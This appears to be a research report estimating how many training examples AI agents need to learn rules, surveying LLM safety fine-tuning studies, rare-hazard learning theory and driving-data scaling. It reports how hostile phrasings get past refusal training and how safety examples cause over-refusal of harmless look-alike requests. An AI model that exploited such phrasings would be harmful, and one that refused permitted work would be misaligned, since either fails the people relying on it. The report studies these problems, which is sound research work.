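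| Safety examples | Refusals, Llama 7B | Refusals, Llama 13B | Answers to avoid, Llama 7B | Answers to avoid, Llama 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.4% | 14.5% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 300 | 9.7% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 5.2% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0% | 0.6% |

Ten times as many refusal examples reduced harmful answers by a factor of about 6 in the smaller model and 15 in the larger one, broadly in line with the 1/N rate for correct labels. However, the results differed greatly between kinds of request. Of the smaller model's 80 harmful answers after 100 refusals, 70 were responses to the requests for hateful claims.

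Learning from breaches took far fewer examples. Penalising 100 harmful answers worked about as well as training on 1,000 refusals. Most of this advantage came from extending the penalty to answers with similar meanings. When Lu and colleagues penalised only the exact harmful answers, the smaller model still gave 55 harmful answers after 100 examples, compared with 5 under the extended penalty.

### Choosing the examples

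Fine-tuning a model on unrelated data can weaken its safety training. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked which safety examples best prevent this. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' collection.

That collection contains refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, ordinary answers to harmless requests and some needless refusals, such as declining to research a state's robbery laws. Pham and colleagues added 50 examples of each type in turn, and refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. They then chose only such refusals and spread them evenly across kinds of harm. The table gives the share of harmful requests in hostile phrasings that the model answered unsafely, which was about 58% without safety examples.

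| Safety examples | Random choice | Refusals spread across kinds of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 350 | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Careful selection helps, but it doesn't save many examples. About 200 random examples would match the 20.4% that the selected ones reach with 150, and at 1,000 examples the difference is within the margin of error. The paper's main claim, that harm can fall by up to 41%, comes from one run with 100 selected examples, and the same selection method did slightly worse with 150. Using 100 random examples reduced the harm score by 22%.

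The curve also flattens. Adding 200 examples to the first 50 cut the violation rate by 36 percentage points, but adding 500 to the first 500 cut it by less than 2. If the rate kept falling at the pace of that last doubling, halving it would take about 11 times as many examples. A few hundred examples may therefore be enough for a firm that can accept a 10% violation rate, but this curve gives little reason to expect 0.1% from a few thousand.

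The starting model matters at least as much as the choice of examples. After 100 random examples, Llama 3 had a harm score of 1.80 on a scale from 0 to 4. Llama 3 Instruct, which had already received safety training, scored 0.83.

### A thousand examples for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and training a model to do this can make it less safe. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning responded safely to 45.4% of harmful requests, compared with 80.7% for the corresponding ordinary chat model.

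Wang and colleagues raised the reasoning model's rate to 93.3% with 1,000 examples. They began with about 530,000 harmful requests and removed duplicates, which left 41,000. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a response to each one, with reasoning based on a written safety policy. GPT-4o gave full marks to only 2,368 responses, and the researchers kept a varied set of 1,000. With 1,000 less carefully filtered examples, the rate was 83.9%.

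More examples of a poorer kind did not make up the difference. SafeChain, an earlier dataset, gave a rate of 67.1% with 1,000 random examples and 70.6% with all 40,000. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) similarly reports that selecting examples reduces the number needed. In its tests, 700 selected examples made models about as safe as the full set of 40,000 did, while two other selection methods needed 5,616 and 21,566.

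Some refusals are poor training examples because the reasoning behind them is flawed. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) found many examples in which DeepSeek-R1 refused a harmful request but hesitated over its framing, such as a role the user had asked it to play. These examples passed a safety filter. In training sets of 250 examples, replacing all the flawed reasoning reduced successful attacks on a 7-billion-parameter model from 45% to 21%, but replacing all of it except this hesitation made no difference.

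Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of examples from 100 to 2,000. They concluded that about 1,000 were enough for strong safety and worked much better than 100.

The figure of 1,000 understates how much material these methods need. Wang and colleagues generated and scored 41,000 responses to get their 1,000 examples, and the responses came from a much larger model that could already refuse. Zhang and colleagues' 1,000 examples, however, were variations on only 200 harmful questions. A firm would also have to find the exposures. If it relied on records of ordinary work, and 1 task in 200 contained an exposure, it would need about 100,000 tasks to collect 500.

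None of these experiments trained an agent to keep an unstated workplace rule. The workplace tests described earlier measured leak rates for existing agents, not for agents fine-tuned on different numbers of examples. An unstated workplace rule could well be harder to learn than refusing harmful requests, and may take more examples. A harmful request usually sounds harmful, while a contractor's request for the background to a complaint sounds reasonable.

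### Plain requests and hostile ones

A model can refuse nearly all plainly worded harmful requests and still answer many that are phrased to get around a refusal. The table gives the share of harmful requests that reasoning models answered before and after fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples. The first three rows come from *R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to judge in one sentence whether a request is harmful before working on an answer. The other rows come from Zhang and colleagues, who used 50 test questions.

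| Model | Training examples | Plain requests | Hostile phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 8B | R1-ACT | 75.7% → 4.2% | 89.6% → 21.2% |
| R1-distilled 7B | R1-ACT | 74.4% → 6.7% | 86.0% → 31.6% |
| R1-distilled 7B | STAR-1 | 74.4% → 6.7% | 86.0% → 51.2% |
| R1-distilled 7B | DeepSeek-R1's responses, with stricter instructions | 60% → 4% | 66% → 12% |
| Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-R1's responses, with stricter instructions | 4% → 0% | 92% → 18% |
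| Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-R1's ordinary responses | 4% → 8% | 92% → 90% |

After training, the rate for hostile phrasings was at least three times the rate for plain requests in every row. Testing only plain requests can therefore be misleading. Before any extra training, Qwen3-14B answered only 2 of 50 plain requests but 46 of the same 50 when they were phrased in a hostile way. Training it on a thousand ordinary responses from DeepSeek-R1 barely changed these results.

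An average over all harmful requests would not reveal the problem if hostile phrasings were uncommon. If 1 in 100 harmful requests had hostile phrasing, the 8B model's average violation rate after training would be 4.4%, compared with 4.2% for plain requests alone.

The early results with small numbers of examples concern plain requests. Bianchi and colleagues tested direct requests because these are the most common, and they expected experts to find ways around their models' refusals. Even a harmless difference in wording affected what their models learned, as models trained on questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests written as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The later studies report large improvements on hostile phrasings, but Zhang and colleagues' training examples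 also used hostile phrasings, so their models had some preparation for the test.

The measured rate also depends on how the answers are judged. Wang and colleagues used a classifier that decides whether a response is unsafe, and found that their 7B model responded unsafely to 12.4% of 250 hostile prompts. When In and colleagues tested the same training set with prompts from the same collection, they asked a language model whether each response complied with the request, and the figure was 51.2%. Depending on the judge, 1,000 examples could therefore seem enough to get the violation rate below 15%, or far too few.

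### Refusing harmless requests

A refusal of a harmless request is a false prohibition. Researchers usually measure these refusals with prompts that only look harmful, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. Refusal rates on these prompts are much higher than they would be on ordinary requests, because researchers design the prompts to provoke mistakes.

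Safety examples can cause these mistakes because they fit too many possible rules. If every training request that mentions killing is harmful, "refuse any request that mentions killing" fits the examples. Adding a harmless request about killing a Python process to the examples rules it out, just as the supplier's invoice ruled out "never forward anything outside the firm".

A hundred such examples can make a large difference, at some cost in safety.

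| Study and model | Harmless examples added | Harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| In and colleagues, 7B | 100 | 4.1% → 17.1% | 77.6% → 30.4% |
| In and colleagues, 8B | 100 | 7.8% → 9.8% | 74.8% → 12.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B, three training sets | 100 | 1.3–2.0% → 4.0–7.3% | up to 54.7% → 6.7–12.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, average of two models | up to 915 | 6.0% → 9.7% | 31.1% → 21.9% |

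The loss of safety varies widely. The 8B model of In and colleagues became much more useful and only slightly less safe, but their 7B model answered four times as many harmful requests as before.

Lu and colleagues found that models refuse harmless requests even when their training data contains no refusals. The safer their models became, the more harmless requests they refused, and this trade-off followed the same curve whether the training examples were refusals or answers to avoid. The researchers then added 3,335 harmless look-alikes with answers from another language model. This made Llama 7B less safe, and when they strengthened the penalty for harmful answers to compensate, it started to reply in languages other than English. They had added more than three harmless look-alikes for every harmful example, whereas the studies in the table added at most about one.

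The trade-off can vary, however. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes changes to a reinforcement learning method that reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals of harmless requests that look harmful from 14.4% to 1.2%. The model's accuracy on reasoning tests also rose slightly.

### Bringing out a rule or teaching it

A few hundred examples seem too few to teach a model what counts as harmful, from fraud to dangerous medical advice. The usual explanation is that the model learned this in pretraining and fine-tuning only teaches it to apply what it knows. This is a version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models gain nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches them a style of response.

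Several experiments support this explanation. In and colleagues asked reasoning models to label 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. The reasoning models did about as well as ordinary chat models, even though they would often have answered the harmful requests. Telling the 8B model to judge each request before responding cut the share of harmful requests it answered from 82.7% to 51.0%, without any training. Bianchi and colleagues saw a similar gap between opinions and behaviour. Their model without safety examples would disagree with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but write an argument for it when told to.

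*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tries to measure how much of what a model gains from alignment training is superficial. It isolates the superficial part, adds only that part to the original model, and compares the result with the fully trained model. The superficial part accounted for much of the improvement, especially in safety, but not all of it.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that performs it to a given standard. It restates the hypothesis as the claim that, for many difficult tasks, this program becomes short once it can use a pretrained model. In the paper's experiments, programs as small as 151 kilobytes, or 1.2 million bits, were enough for strong performance on some tasks.

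That is tiny compared with a language model, but it is a lot of information to learn from examples. A program of b bits is one of about 2^b possible programs, so by the formula for finite lists, about (0.69b + 3)/ε labelled examples are enough when δ is 5%. With ε at 1%, that is 993 examples for a rule of 10 bits and about 83 million for one of 1.2 million bits. These are upper bounds, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues studied mathematics, translation and instruction following, not prohibitions. But for this formula to explain why 1,000 examples are enough, pretraining must have narrowed the choice to roughly a thousand rules.

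Critics of the hypothesis point out that performance often keeps improving through a great deal of fine-tuning. They argue that if the model already had the necessary knowledge, a few examples should bring it to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who attribute this objection to Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025), found partial support for it. Pretrained models could perform strongly, but reaching their best performance typically took programs of megabytes or gigabytes. The models could do the same with much shorter programs only after further training.

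The form of the examples also matters more than it should if they only had to bring out a rule the model had already learned. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on 1,000 identical refusals with no reasoning, the average success rate of attacks fell from 60.0% to 1.3% for Qwen3-14B but stayed at 63.3% for the R1-distilled 7B model. Yet when In and colleagues trained that same 7B model on refusals without their reasoning steps, the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 79.2% to 3.3%. One difference is that Zhang and colleagues also included 100 harmless requests with full reasoning, so their model may have learned to refuse only when it didn't reason. A model that can identify harmful requests may still not learn to refuse them from 1,000 examples.

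### Rules invented for an experiment

A better test uses a rule that pretraining can't have supplied. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) does this with sentences about people who have features such as a name and a job. Invented rules connect these features, so a sentence about Alice might have to give her a particular job. Some sentences in the data follow the rules, some break them and some are neutral. Fine-tuning worked better after a pretraining curriculum with an imbalanced mixture than after one with a balanced mixture. The researchers also varied the amount of data and the number of rules, from 5 to 40, to check how far this result extends.

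Fine-tuning can affect whether a model follows an arbitrary rule, but the number of examples it takes depends on what the model saw earlier. The experiment is only limited evidence that fine-tuning teaches new rules, because the model could already have encountered the invented rules in the researchers' own pretraining.

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) examines rules built from logical parts. After fine-tuning on some of these rules, a language model did better on others it had not seen, provided they used the same logical parts. The paper leaves open whether the model learned new concepts or began to give more weight to ones it already had, but favours the second explanation because the model was already good at the task before fine-tuning and afterwards still did no better than chance on some rules that people can learn.

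The NormGym results described earlier also suggest that current models struggle to work out unfamiliar rules. Those models learned from experience within a task rather than from fine-tuning, so the results don't show how many training examples they would have needed.

Researchers could settle the dispute by fine-tuning the same model on a familiar prohibition and an invented one of the same form, using the same numbers of examples for each. For the office agent, the familiar rule might be not to forward customers' messages, and the invented one not to forward messages that arrived on a Tuesday. If fine-tuning mainly brings out familiar rules, the Tuesday rule should need many more examples. None of the studies above made this comparison, so their figures of a few hundred to a thousand apply only to a rule that appears many times in pretraining data.

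The office rule probably falls somewhere in between. Pretraining data contains plenty of text about keeping customers' information confidential, so a few hundred examples might be enough to stop most forwarding. But the agent would have to learn from the firm's own examples that staff may forward complaints to the firm's outside lawyer, and whether a supplier who also buys from the firm counts as a customer.

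## Whether rare hazards need more examples than common tasks

An agent needs about as many examples to learn a rule about a rare hazard as to learn one about a common task, but it has to work through many more ordinary tasks to encounter those examples. Rare hazards are also often more serious, more varied and harder for standard training to pick up. These effects multiply the amount of data needed by very different factors, and sometimes rarity does not increase it at all.

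### How rarity stretches the wait

Suppose the office agent has 1,000 candidate rules, and the firm wants to be 95% sure of a violation rate of at most 1%. By the formula for finite lists, about 990 labelled exposures are enough, whatever the exposure frequency, q. At a complaints desk where half the tasks contain an exposure, collecting 990 exposures takes about 2,000 tasks. At q = 1/200, it takes about 198,000. A firm that handles 200 tasks a day would then see one exposure a day on average and need about 990 days.

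Applying the formula to all tasks, with ε set to the equivalent overall rate of 0.005%, gives the same answer. If someone can pick the exposures out of an archive, the number of labels falls back to 990, but the archive must still contain that many exposures.

Some events are so rare that no archive contains enough examples of them. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put the average distance between fatal crashes at about 100 million miles for a car that drives as safely as people do. At that rate, collecting 990 fatal crashes would take about 99 billion miles of driving. Fortunately, exposures, meaning situations in which a careless driver could have killed someone, are far more common than breaches such as fatal crashes.

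### Graver hazards need a lower violation rate

A firm would probably not accept the same violation rate for every hazard. Suppose it decides how much expected harm per task it can tolerate. That harm is q × v × c, where v is the violation rate and c is the cost of one breach. For a limit of b per task, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The violation rate must be at most b/(qc).
2. With 1,000 candidates and δ at 5%, the number of exposures needed is 9.9 divided by that rate, or 9.9qc/b.
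3. Each exposure takes 1/q tasks to turn up, so the number of tasks needed is 9.9c/b.

Rare hazards don't need more examples than common tasks, because the exposure frequency cancels out. A rarer hazard takes longer to show up, but a higher failure rate is acceptable when it does. The table uses a limit of 5p per task.

| Exposure frequency | Cost of a breach | Violation rate allowed | Exposures needed | Ordinary tasks needed |
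|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | £1,000 | 1% | 990 | 198,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | £1,000 | 10% | 99 | 198,000 |
| 1 in 200 | £1 million | 0.001% | 990,000 | 198 million |
| 1 in 2,000 | £1 million | 0.01% | 99,000 | 198 million |

On this view, a hazard needs disproportionately more data if it is grave, but not if it is merely rare. A hazard can be too rare to be worth learning about. If a £1,000 leak is possible in only 1 task of 200,000, an agent that has never learned the rule costs the firm an average of 0.1p per task, which is well within the limit. Rarity does raise the cost if the firm insists on the same violation rate everywhere, perhaps because it owes every customer the same protection.

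The last two rows are worst cases. If every wrong candidate errs at many exposures, the error falls exponentially, and a few hundred exposures could be enough for either row.

Training often counts every mistake equally, however serious it is. An agent can therefore meet a 1% limit on average error and still break the office rule every time it applies, if the rule applies rarely enough.

More examples don't necessarily correct this. Suppose none of the agent's candidate policies is perfect. Policy A never forwards a customer's message but gets 2% of the other tasks wrong. Policy B forwards the message whenever the hazard arises but gets only 1% of the other tasks wrong. A's average error is 1.99% and B's is 1.50%, so a learner that minimises average error should choose B, and extra data only makes that choice more likely. Counting each breach as three ordinary mistakes would make A the better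 choice.

### Hazards of many kinds

Real exposures come in many kinds, some of which turn up only once in several years, though this report has so far treated them all as alike. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) calculated how error falls when a learner has to see every kind of case for itself. His learner remembers the right answer for each kind it has seen and fails on all others. Its expected error after n examples is therefore the missing mass, the share of all cases that belong to kinds it has not yet seen.

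If there are m equally common kinds, the error is (1 − 1/m)^n, which falls exponentially. But many real collections have a long tail, with a few common kinds and a great many rare ones. The frequencies of words in a text are a familiar example. Suppose the share of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), where α is a positive constant. The error then follows a power law, for these reasons:

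1. After n examples, the learner has probably seen the kinds whose share is above 1/n and missed most of the rarer ones.
2. The shares fall to 1/n at about rank n^(1/(1+α)).
3. All the kinds beyond rank i together make up a share proportional to 1/i^α.
4. Putting the rank from step 2 into step 3 gives an error proportional to n^(−α/(1+α)).

The error falls as 1/√n when α = 1 and as n^(−1/3) when α = 1/2. The table shows how many exposures the learner needs before unseen kinds make up no more than a given share.

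| Kinds of exposure | 10% unseen | 1% unseen | 0.1% unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equally common kinds | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| Long tail, α = 1 | 48 | 4,800 | 480,000 |
| Long tail, α = 1/2 | 830 | 830,000 | 830 million |

The office agent breaks the rule in only 1 in 5 unfamiliar exposures, so it can reach a violation rate of 1% while 5% of exposures are still of unseen kinds. With a long tail and α = 1, that takes about 38,000 tasks, compared with the earlier figure of about 6,000 for ten equally common kinds. The gap widens as the target gets stricter. Reaching 0.1% takes about 11,000 tasks with ten kinds but 3.8 million with the long tail.

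Common tasks, like rare hazards, include many unusual cases. A firm can usually tolerate an occasional mistake in booking an unusual room, but when a hazard is grave, it has to get much rarer cases right.

Hutter's model is deliberately simple, and its learner never generalises from one kind to another. When kinds share an underlying structure, a learner can learn many of them at once. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) examines data built from several levels of rules, and finds that error stays high until the learner has enough examples to infer the rules, then drops. Each extra level multiplies the number of examples needed. A firm teaching an agent this kind of rule might see no progress for a long time, even though the agent was close to learning it.

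Feldman (2019) shows in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that when data has a long tail, a learner should usually memorise an example it has seen only once, even though the example might be a mistake or too unusual to recur. From one example, the learner can't distinguish a kind that makes up about 1 case in n, which is likely to return, from a much rarer kind. If it ignores all single examples, it misses the kinds that are likely to return.

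Feldman's illustration has 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds, where the i-th most common kind has a share proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With ten equally common labels, the best possible learner is wrong about 15% of the time, and a learner that doesn't fit these single examples is wrong about 22% of the time.

The office firm could easily lose its rarest lessons if it deleted one-off cases as probable errors, or used a privacy method that stops the agent from memorising individual customers' messages. Feldman's theory explains why such limits on memorisation can do the most damage to the least frequent groups in the data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised examples also help a learner deal with new combinations of rare features.

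### A weak signal among ordinary tasks

Even when an archive contains enough exposures, standard training may make poor use of them. A neural network learns in small steps, and at each step the training program averages the changes computed from each example in a batch. Liu and Feng argue that ordinary examples outweigh the rare ones in this average.

Suppose each exposure pushes the office agent one unit towards the rule, and each ordinary task pushes it one unit towards or away from the rule at random. A batch of 1,000 tasks contains about five exposures, which together push the agent 5 units towards the rule. The pushes from the other 995 tasks cancel out on average, but in any one batch they typically leave a net push of about 32 units in one direction or the other. The push from the exposures becomes twice as large as the typical random push only in a batch of about 160,000 tasks. A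 batch of only five exposures gives the same 5-unit push with no random push from ordinary tasks.

Let ρ (rho) be the share of examples that carry information about the hazard. The training program can estimate the change by averaging over all the examples, or it can first set the contribution of the uninformative ones to zero. Both estimates are right on average, but the variance of the first is at least 1/ρ times that of the second. That is at least 200 times for the office agent, and at least a million times for a hazard that arises in one example out of a million.

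The proof assumes that informative and uninformative examples change the network equally. Liu and Feng defend this mainly for the start of training, when the network's settings are still random. Later, the agent handles most ordinary tasks correctly, so those tasks should produce smaller changes and add less noise. The factor of 1/ρ is therefore too pessimistic for an already competent agent. It also reflects wasted computation more than missing information, since the same informative examples work much better once someone separates them from the rest.

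For a car, the informative examples include near misses as well as crashes, because the learner has to compare what worked with what failed. The uneventful minutes before a crash are not informative. The office equivalent of a near miss is an exposure at which the employee sent a summary, and an archive containing only leaks would omit such cases.

Statistical theory gives a similar result for how much information a dataset contains. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) examines a standard method for estimating how each feature of a case affects the chance of a rare event. As the data grow and the event stays rare, the variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of events, not the total number of cases.

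When each feature has only a weak effect, Wang's formulas make the variance roughly proportional to

1/(number of events) + 1/(number of other cases)

Suppose the firm has 500 forbidden cases and 99,500 permitted ones. Adding a million permitted cases would reduce the variance by less than 0.5%, but adding 500 forbidden ones would nearly halve it. Discarding all but 5,000 of the permitted cases would increase the variance by less than 10%. Copying the forbidden cases to balance the data adds no information, and Wang shows that it can make the estimates less precise.

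These results suggest that a firm should report how many separate exposures to the rule its agent had in training, because an agent trained on 100,000 tasks may have had only 500 chances to learn it.

### What driving data show

The largest experiments on rare hazards come from driving. Car makers have recorded hundreds of thousands of hours of driving, and human drivers follow many rules that nobody has programmed into the car.

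Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained driving policies on 6.4 million ten-second segments recorded in San Francisco. A separate model scored each segment by how likely a planning program was to crash or nearly crash in it. The researchers then trained the same kind of behaviour cloning policy either on all segments or only on the highest-scoring ones. The table gives the share of simulated test segments in which the policy hit something or left the road.

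| Training segments | Hardest 1% of tests | Hardest 10% of tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (6.4 million) | 9.74% | 6.72% | 4.35% |
| Hardest 10% (400,000) | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% |
| Hardest 1% (40,000) | 7.66% | 7.84% | 6.85% |

The policy trained on everything failed more than twice as often in the hardest segments as it did overall. This doesn't show that rarity was the cause, because the researchers chose those segments for being dangerous. Comparing training sets is more informative. Training on the hardest tenth cut failures in the hardest tests by 41% with one-sixteenth as much data, and it also helped across the full range of tests. These results are consistent with routine driving adding little information about hazards and a lot of noise.

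However, the policy trained on the hardest 1%, with 40,000 segments, did worse than the policy trained on everything, both on the hardest 10% of tests and on the full set. Perhaps it had seen too little ordinary driving to steer well, and more hazard training would not make up for that.

A clearer signal helped more than a better choice of segments. When Lu and colleagues added a penalty for getting too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road, failures in the hardest tests fell from 5.79% to 2.59% with the same 400,000 segments. The car also drove more hesitantly, covering 88% of the distance a human driver did, compared with 98% before. Some of the remaining failures happened because the other vehicles replayed recorded movements and couldn't react to the car.

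*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has the most direct comparison of rare and common cases. The researchers collected about 4 million demonstrations and sorted them into 23 scenario types. Across all types, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path fell in proportion to N^(−0.188), where N is the number of demonstrations, so quadrupling the data cut the distance by about 23%.

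The researchers then kept the total at 2 million demonstrations but increased the share of two scenario types that the model handled badly. For joining a main road from a side road, they raised the number of examples from 643 to 2,569, and the error fell by about a quarter. For the other type, they raised the number from 4,972 to 21,836, and the error fell by about a third.

Quadrupling a rare scenario's own examples therefore reduced its error slightly more than quadrupling the whole collection reduced the average error. The rare scenarios were no harder to improve with the same proportional increase in examples. Quadrupling the rare scenario's examples took about 1,900 extra demonstrations, whereas quadrupling a collection of 2 million takes 6 million more.

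The results for different manoeuvres in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) fit the same pattern fairly well. The driving data grew from 16 to 8,192 hours, of which 91.8% was lane keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes. The fitted curve for lane changes was flatter than the one for lane keeping, but the last doubling of the data reduced the error by 2.5% for both and by 3.5% for turns. The rarer manoeuvres had much larger errors throughout, but this may be because they are harder to predict.

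All of them seemed to need much more data to improve further. Naumann and colleagues estimated that reducing the overall error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, and reducing it by 5% would take 273,000. Part of the problem was the network's small size. A larger one matched its final error with about 63% less data, and the reduction was greatest for lane changes, at 78%.

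All these curves measure how closely a planned path follows a human driver's, which is a poor guide to safety. When Naumann and colleagues let their models control a simulated car on a motorway, the distance between failures levelled off at around 1 km after 256 hours of training data. The test was mostly lane keeping, the most common task, so rarity can't explain the plateau. They attribute it partly to small mistakes that took the car into positions no demonstration covered. Zheng and colleagues also found no power law once their model was in control. Its score for obeying traffic rules rose unevenly with more data, which they attribute to the model never being given the rules explicitly when it learns by imitation.

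*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. The study used a dataset of 447,000 hours of driving, and failures in simulation fell as a power law of computing power, towards a fixed floor. But the network and the data grew together, so the law doesn't isolate the effect of more data. Failures also included driving much faster or slower than the human driver had, so the curve may be a poor guide to rare collisions.

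In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a behaviour cloning policy on up to about 80,000 scenes and found that its collision rate levelled off after about 20,000. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, which could learn from crashes in simulation, collided much less after no more than 10,000 scenes.

Jeon and colleagues also tested whether they could read the future positions of other vehicles from the networks' internal activity. With more data, the networks' average performance improved and they became better at ignoring distant vehicles. In near-collisions, however, they still detected the dangerous vehicle too late, so the skill that mattered most in these rare emergencies lagged behind average performance.

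### Rules practised on harmless cases

The calculations above assume that an agent has to learn about each hazard from examples of that hazard. But one rule may cover both serious and trivial cases. Suppose 1 exposure in 1,000 involves a message that could ruin a customer, and the rest involve trivial messages such as thank-you notes. If the agent had to learn about the ruinous messages separately, it would need 198 million tasks to collect 990 of them. If every rule it is considering treats all customers' messages the same way, it can learn the rule from the trivial messages and apply it to the first ruinous message it has to withhold.

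That saving disappears if a candidate rule makes an exception. Suppose the ruinous messages come up only in lawsuits, and one candidate is "never forward a customer's message outside the firm, except in a lawsuit". An agent could adopt that rule and have a violation rate of only 0.1%. One labelled example from a lawsuit would rule it out, but the firm needs about 3,000 exposures, or 600,000 tasks, for a 95% chance of seeing one.

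A driving study provides some evidence that skills do carry over. Zheng and colleagues removed two types of scenario from the training data, passing an obstacle at high speed and waiting to turn. After training on 50,000 demonstrations of other scenarios, the model did worse on these two than on similar scenes it had trained on. With 2 million demonstrations, the gap was much smaller, and the model did better at passing obstacles at high speed than in some familiar scenes. It had apparently combined fast driving with what it had learned about passing obstacles slowly. The study again measured the planned path, so it doesn't establish that the car would have avoided a collision.

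*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a driving model in rare situations such as roadworks and encounters with unusual vehicles. Before fine-tuning, the model collided in 58.8% of them. Fine-tuning on 10,000 randomly chosen trajectories reduced that to 11.1%, and adding examples of rare events reduced it to zero. Most of the improvement thus came from data that nobody had selected for hazards. The benefit of the rare examples is uncertain, because the percentages imply only about 18 test scenes. Adding those examples eliminated the last two collisions, but adding more from another source brought one back.

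Practising a pointless rule can help agents learn a useful one. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) simulates agents that gather berries, some of which are poisonous. The poison acts after a delay, so agents find it hard to connect the illness with the berry. Making the poisonous berry taboo helps, because other agents immediately punish anyone who eats it. When a harmless berry is also taboo, agents learn to punish violations and respect the taboos faster and more reliably, and they do better as a group in the middle stages of learning.

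The pointless taboo gave the agents more practice at punishing and complying, and both skills carried over to the taboo that mattered. A firm could get a similar effect by requiring its agent to check who owns every message before sending it, including messages that anyone may see. The analogy is loose because much of the benefit in the simulation came from a community learning to enforce rules, whereas the office agent learns from staff who already know them. A pointless rule can also teach the agent false prohibitions.

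People can wrongly learn that breaking a rule is safe if a breach causes no harm and nobody reacts. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues reported in 2004 that people who learn about a gamble by trying it out choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are, while people who read the odds make the opposite error. The researchers considered two explanations for the first error, that people rely on small samples and that they give recent outcomes too much weight.

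Small samples alone could mislead the firm's staff. If 1 leak in 20 causes visible harm, an employee who has forwarded ten customers' messages has a 60% chance of having seen no harm. That employee may reasonably conclude that forwarding is safe, and will then give the agent demonstrations that break the rule.

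## Ways to learn a rule from fewer examples

Collecting 990 exposures to the office agent's rule takes 198,000 tasks, most of which have nothing to do with the rule. A firm can avoid waiting for exposures by choosing or inventing the cases it labels, writing the rule down, or letting the agent ask when it is unsure. These methods can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed, but they require something in place of the missing examples, such as a realistic simulation or an employee's time.

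### Asking about the boundary

Suppose staff may give discounts up to an unwritten limit, and the firm has a long list of discounts customers have requested. The agent asks a manager about the median discount on the list. If the manager would permit it, the limit is in the upper half, so the agent next asks about the middle of that half. Each answer halves the share of cases still in doubt, so about log₂(1/ε) questions reduce it to ε.

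Random labelled cases narrow the gap much more slowly. A cautious learner permits discounts only up to the largest one it has seen a manager permit. It needs about 3/ε random labelled cases to be 95% sure that it wrongly forbids at most a share ε of cases.

| Largest acceptable error | Questions chosen by halving | Random labelled cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 14 | 29,956 |

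How many questions an agent saves by choosing which cases to ask about depends on the candidate rules. With 1,000 candidates, ten questions are enough if there is always a case that half of the remaining candidates permit and half forbid. But if each candidate forbids a different one of 1,000 outside addresses, a question about one address usually rules out only one candidate, and the agent may need 999 questions.

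A wrong answer also does more harm than a wrong label in a random sample, because the search then continues in the wrong half and never returns. Suppose managers get 10% of verdicts wrong, independently of one another. If the agent puts each of its seven questions to seven managers and takes the majority view, the chance that at least one majority is wrong is about 2%. This takes 49 answers, still far fewer than 299.

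Asking for demonstrations is less direct, since the learner chooses the situation but the demonstrator chooses what to do in it. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, developed a method for robots that have to learn the shape of an unknown obstacle. The demonstrators take the shortest smooth path they can, and the method works as follows:

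1. It finds the points where a demonstrated path bends for no known reason. The path must be touching the obstacle there.
2. From these points, it fits a statistical model that estimates which places are forbidden and how uncertain each estimate is.
3. It draws several plausible obstacles from the model and finds the most uncertain point on the edge of each.
4. It asks for a demonstration with a start and a goal chosen so that the shortest path should press against the obstacle near that point.

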